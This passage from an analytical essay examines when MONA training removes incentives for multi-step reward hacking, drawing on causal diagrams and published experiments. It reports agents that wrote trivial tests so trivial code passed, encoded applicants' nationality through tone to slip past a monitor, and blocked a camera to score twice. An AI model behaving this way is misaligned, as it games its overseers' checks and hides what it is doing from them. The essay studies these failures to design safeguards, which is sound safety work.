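The reason for omitting g is stronger, because anyone can check the code that updates the agent. But later results could also influence what training favours through routes other than that code.

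### Approvers who learn from outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. In the first three, the overseer or a more powerful predictor judges the action without observing what follows. In the fourth, the overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or the real environment, and scores the action by the result. In the fifth, the agent finishes it in a simulator. In the sixth, the overseer watches the agent finish the real task and repeats the calculation used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

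Only the sixth clearly draws arrow e. The fourth and fifth are harder to classify, because the outcome the approver sees need not be the one that follows. They add a new variable, the outcome of the trial run, in the middle of the arrow S→A. A path then runs from the action through the trial outcome to the approval, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the trial outcome. The theorem's conclusion about the *actual* future can still hold, but that would help little if the agent learned to rig the trial.

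When the approver is retrained on later results, whether f is present for an action depends on when that action's score becomes final. If the score is final before the retraining, the retrained approver affects only other actions' scores, and f is absent. If the training software stores old actions and rescores them with the updated approver, later results reach the score through F→P→A→U, and f is present.

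Even with final scores, an approver that learns from outcomes over many rounds starts to resemble the critic in the actor-critic system described earlier. A diagram of a single round can then miss the incentive in the same way.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward that an optimal policy would go on to collect, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the entire episode. They use this result to show that the method can perform well. We also infer from it that if the reward is flawed and the optimal policy is a hack, this kind of approval will teach the agent the hack one step at a time. The approver needs to know only the current state and action, so e, f and g can all be missing.

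This is the same problem as with the click model trained on users whose opinions had already changed. It can also occur without human error. Farquhar and colleagues describe a prediction market whose traders notice that an agent has hidden useful but forbidden information in its work. The traders correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer approves the action without knowing why they predicted it.

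### A channel opened by the training procedure

Researchers had already found a way for arrow g to appear in a system trained only on immediate results. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they receive later. They call the incentive to do this *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and asked whether a change in training procedure could reveal it.

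One of the paper's tests is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next turn. An agent that maximizes only its present-turn reward should therefore always defect, and simple learners trained on immediate reward almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The reward stayed the same, and each learner still updated on immediate reward alone. But with large populations, the learners often learned to cooperate, because those that had invested in their own future tended to score better when the best were chosen for copying. The problem grew with larger populations and more frequent copying.

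A single-step diagram of the inner learner would omit this channel. It would show the present reward as the only utility and have no arrow back from the next turn. The update rule would justify that omission, but the diagram would still be wrong about the training procedure as a whole.

Another experiment used a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a test on weak learners could miss the problem. However, the environment was built so that recommendations would change users.

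The paper's remedy was to rotate learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner collected the rewards of its own investment. This brought cooperation in the game close to its level under ordinary training but didn't noticeably reduce the drift in the recommender.

Another experiment used a single Q-learner, which estimates the value of each available action, instead of a population. The agent gave no weight to future reward, yet it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its value estimate for cooperation included the benefit of the previous move. The agent cooperated only from a specially chosen starting point and otherwise always defected, so I would not put much weight on the rate. The mechanism matters more, because training selects a policy that acts at every step, whereas the MONA diagram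 treats one action as the decision.

MONA doesn't require population-based training, but developers commonly compare training runs and keep the ones that work. Farquhar and colleagues report that they chose settings "so that both methods work" and did not tune them to a specific quantity. This is much weaker selection than in population-based training, which copies the best of a large population every few steps. It probably had little effect, but the theorem's diagram doesn't represent it.

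### What the experiments tested

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

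In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on its own summary. The data were rigged so that the right answer matched nationality every time but cash flow only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4, while one that used it could average 1. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

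With ordinary training, the agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same. They ran each method five times.

In the third task, Camera Dropbox, the agent should push one box into a hole on a small grid, but it can score twice if it first blocks a camera that would otherwise end the episode. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates calculated from the original team's released data. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full training, so these figures confirm what the team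 found but are not an independent replication.

The original team also started one set of agents from a policy that always hacked, and MONA trained them out of it. This suggests that MONA does more than keep agents from stumbling on the hack.

These comparisons bear mainly on g. Both methods used the same scores but differed in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. The results show that the route through the update rule matters a great deal when open. They don't test whether selection between training runs could open another route.

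The main comparisons barely test e and f, because the researchers designed the experiments so that both were absent. A fixed model or a precomputed function supplied the approval, and nothing that happened later could change it. No human rater saw a finished transcript, and no approver learned from results during training.

In a further experiment, the researchers scored each loan summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and checking whether the copy reached the right decision. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality in ways the copy would pick up, and the hacking returned. In the terms used above, the frozen copy's decision is a trial outcome inside S→A. The experiment shows that the theorem's conclusion can be correct for the agent's own future while the behaviour it was supposed to prevent returns through the copy's decision.

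Heath tried approvers trained on examples. One classifier predicted whether an action was part of intended behaviour, another predicted whether it was part of a hack, and the difference between the two predictions was used as the approval. The best of these agents never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each configuration once. The classifiers also needed examples labelled as hacks, which would be unavailable in the situation MONA is designed for, because overseers there can't recognise the hack.

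Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge other limits. MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as a program that simply stores the expected answer to each test. It may also reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. They do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. MONA also removes an incentive without ruling out the behaviour, so an agent could still hack out of habit or by accident.

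### The verdict written three ways

With every doubtful arrow drawn, the verdict is short:

> The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards.

The same verdict applies to ordinary reinforcement learning, so a reader choosing between the two methods learns only that calling a method MONA does not guarantee that the theorem's conclusion holds for it.

The conditional version must list all three arrows as absent, because any one of them alone would complete a path from the future to U.

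> This verdict assumes that the immediate reward for an action does not depend on later events. The diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards if the approver scores each action without seeing what followed it (e absent), later results cannot change the approver before its score is final (f absent), and neither the update rule nor the choice between training runs favours actions for their later results (g absent). If any of these arrows is present, the verdict fails. In the published experiments, e and f are taken to be absent because a fixed model or function gave the approval. g is taken to be absent because the update rule does not use later rewards and the researchers say they did not tune their settings to a specific quantity. The verdict does not cover incentives on trial outcomes used for approval, or an approver whose predictions already favour a hack.

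Most of this information is in the original paper, but the theorem has no conditions attached, and the rule about outcomes is in a separate section.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, come closer to conditional reporting. They propose a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true, and they want training to give it no stake in what happens as a result of its answers. They list the causal absences that this requires:

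- The system's deployed predictions are not causes, direct or indirect, of its training data.
- No training signal flows back to the system through its deployed predictions.
- Neither the objective, the update rule nor the choice of which saved version to keep may favour a system because of the consequences of its answers.

The third requirement would rule out the channel that Krueger and colleagues found. Bengio and colleagues also state what their argument leaves out, including misuse and data that someone selected to steer the result.

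Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and the second is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The missing causal links give reason to expect the second quantity to be small but do not prove that it is, and neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice. The paper is therefore a good model for stating conditions but a weaker one for giving grounds. Nobody has yet built a system to the requirements it describes, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a formal version of the third requirement is difficult to test from the system's behaviour.

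Their conditions also apply to one training run at a time. Observed consequences of the predictions may enter the data for the next run, so a causal path remains from the current predictions to the next predictor. They reply that the system gets no reward in the current run for using that path. This answers the concern about a single run, but a developer who plans many runs should also examine a diagram of the whole series.

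For the third version of the verdict, the loan task supplies usable numbers. The calculation is made here. Suppose the score for a summary includes the reward for the final decision, multiplied by a weight w. MONA sets w to 0, and ordinary training without discounting sets it to 1. A summary that secretly conveys nationality can raise the average reward for the decision from 0.4 to 1, a gain of 0.6. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 under both methods, so a neutral summary has an advantage of at most 0.002 in the first step. The coded summary therefore scores higher once

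$$0.6\,w > 0.002, \quad \text{or} \quad w > \tfrac{1}{300}$$

The same threshold applies if the approver adds the decision's full reward to the score of one summary in 300 and the agent can't tell which one. To be 95% confident that the leak rate was lower than that, an auditor would have to trace about 900 scores and find no leak.

Even 1/300 is generous, because it uses the largest penalty consistent with the results. In the programming task, the tolerable weight may be zero. Ten copies of one correct test can earn full marks for correctness, so varied tests have no advantage in the first step, and the slightest credit for passing them would favour the easy ones. A report could say:

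> In the loan task, an optimal agent could begin to encode nationality if as little as 1/300 of the reward for the final decision reached the score for its summary. In the programming task, any amount could be enough to favour trivial tests.

These thresholds describe optimal policies, and real training might not respond to such a weak signal. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many future steps counted towards each action, and agents with short horizons didn't hack. When the hack required more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons also became safe. But a designer can safely lengthen the horizon only by knowing how many steps the hack takes, and the method is meant for hacks that nobody has foreseen.

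### Deciding whether to rely on it

Suppose a company wants to train a coding agent with MONA because it fears hacks that its reviewers would miss. The fully drawn diagram is a reason not to accept the theorem on trust, but the company needs the conditional verdict to decide what to do next. It can settle e and f together by recording a final approval score before the agent takes its next step and never rescoring old actions. This relies on time order, as the saved copy of the click model does. It also rules out slower kinds of approval unless the agent waits for them.

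Arrow g is harder to remove, because developers have to find out whether the agent can do its job, and they will discard versions that can't. They can limit the damage by comparing few versions, comparing them rarely, and judging them on separate tests that the agent cannot influence. Krueger and colleagues found that larger populations and more frequent selection made the problem worse, which supports the first two precautions. None of the three establishes that g is absent, so the company's report should keep its absence as a condition.

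The company can use the thresholds to decide how strict to be. In both language-model tasks, an approver who only occasionally looks ahead could bring back an incentive strong enough to change the best policy. On this evidence, I would rely on MONA to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks only where software enforces the order of scoring, and I would still test the approver for hacks it has learned to approve.
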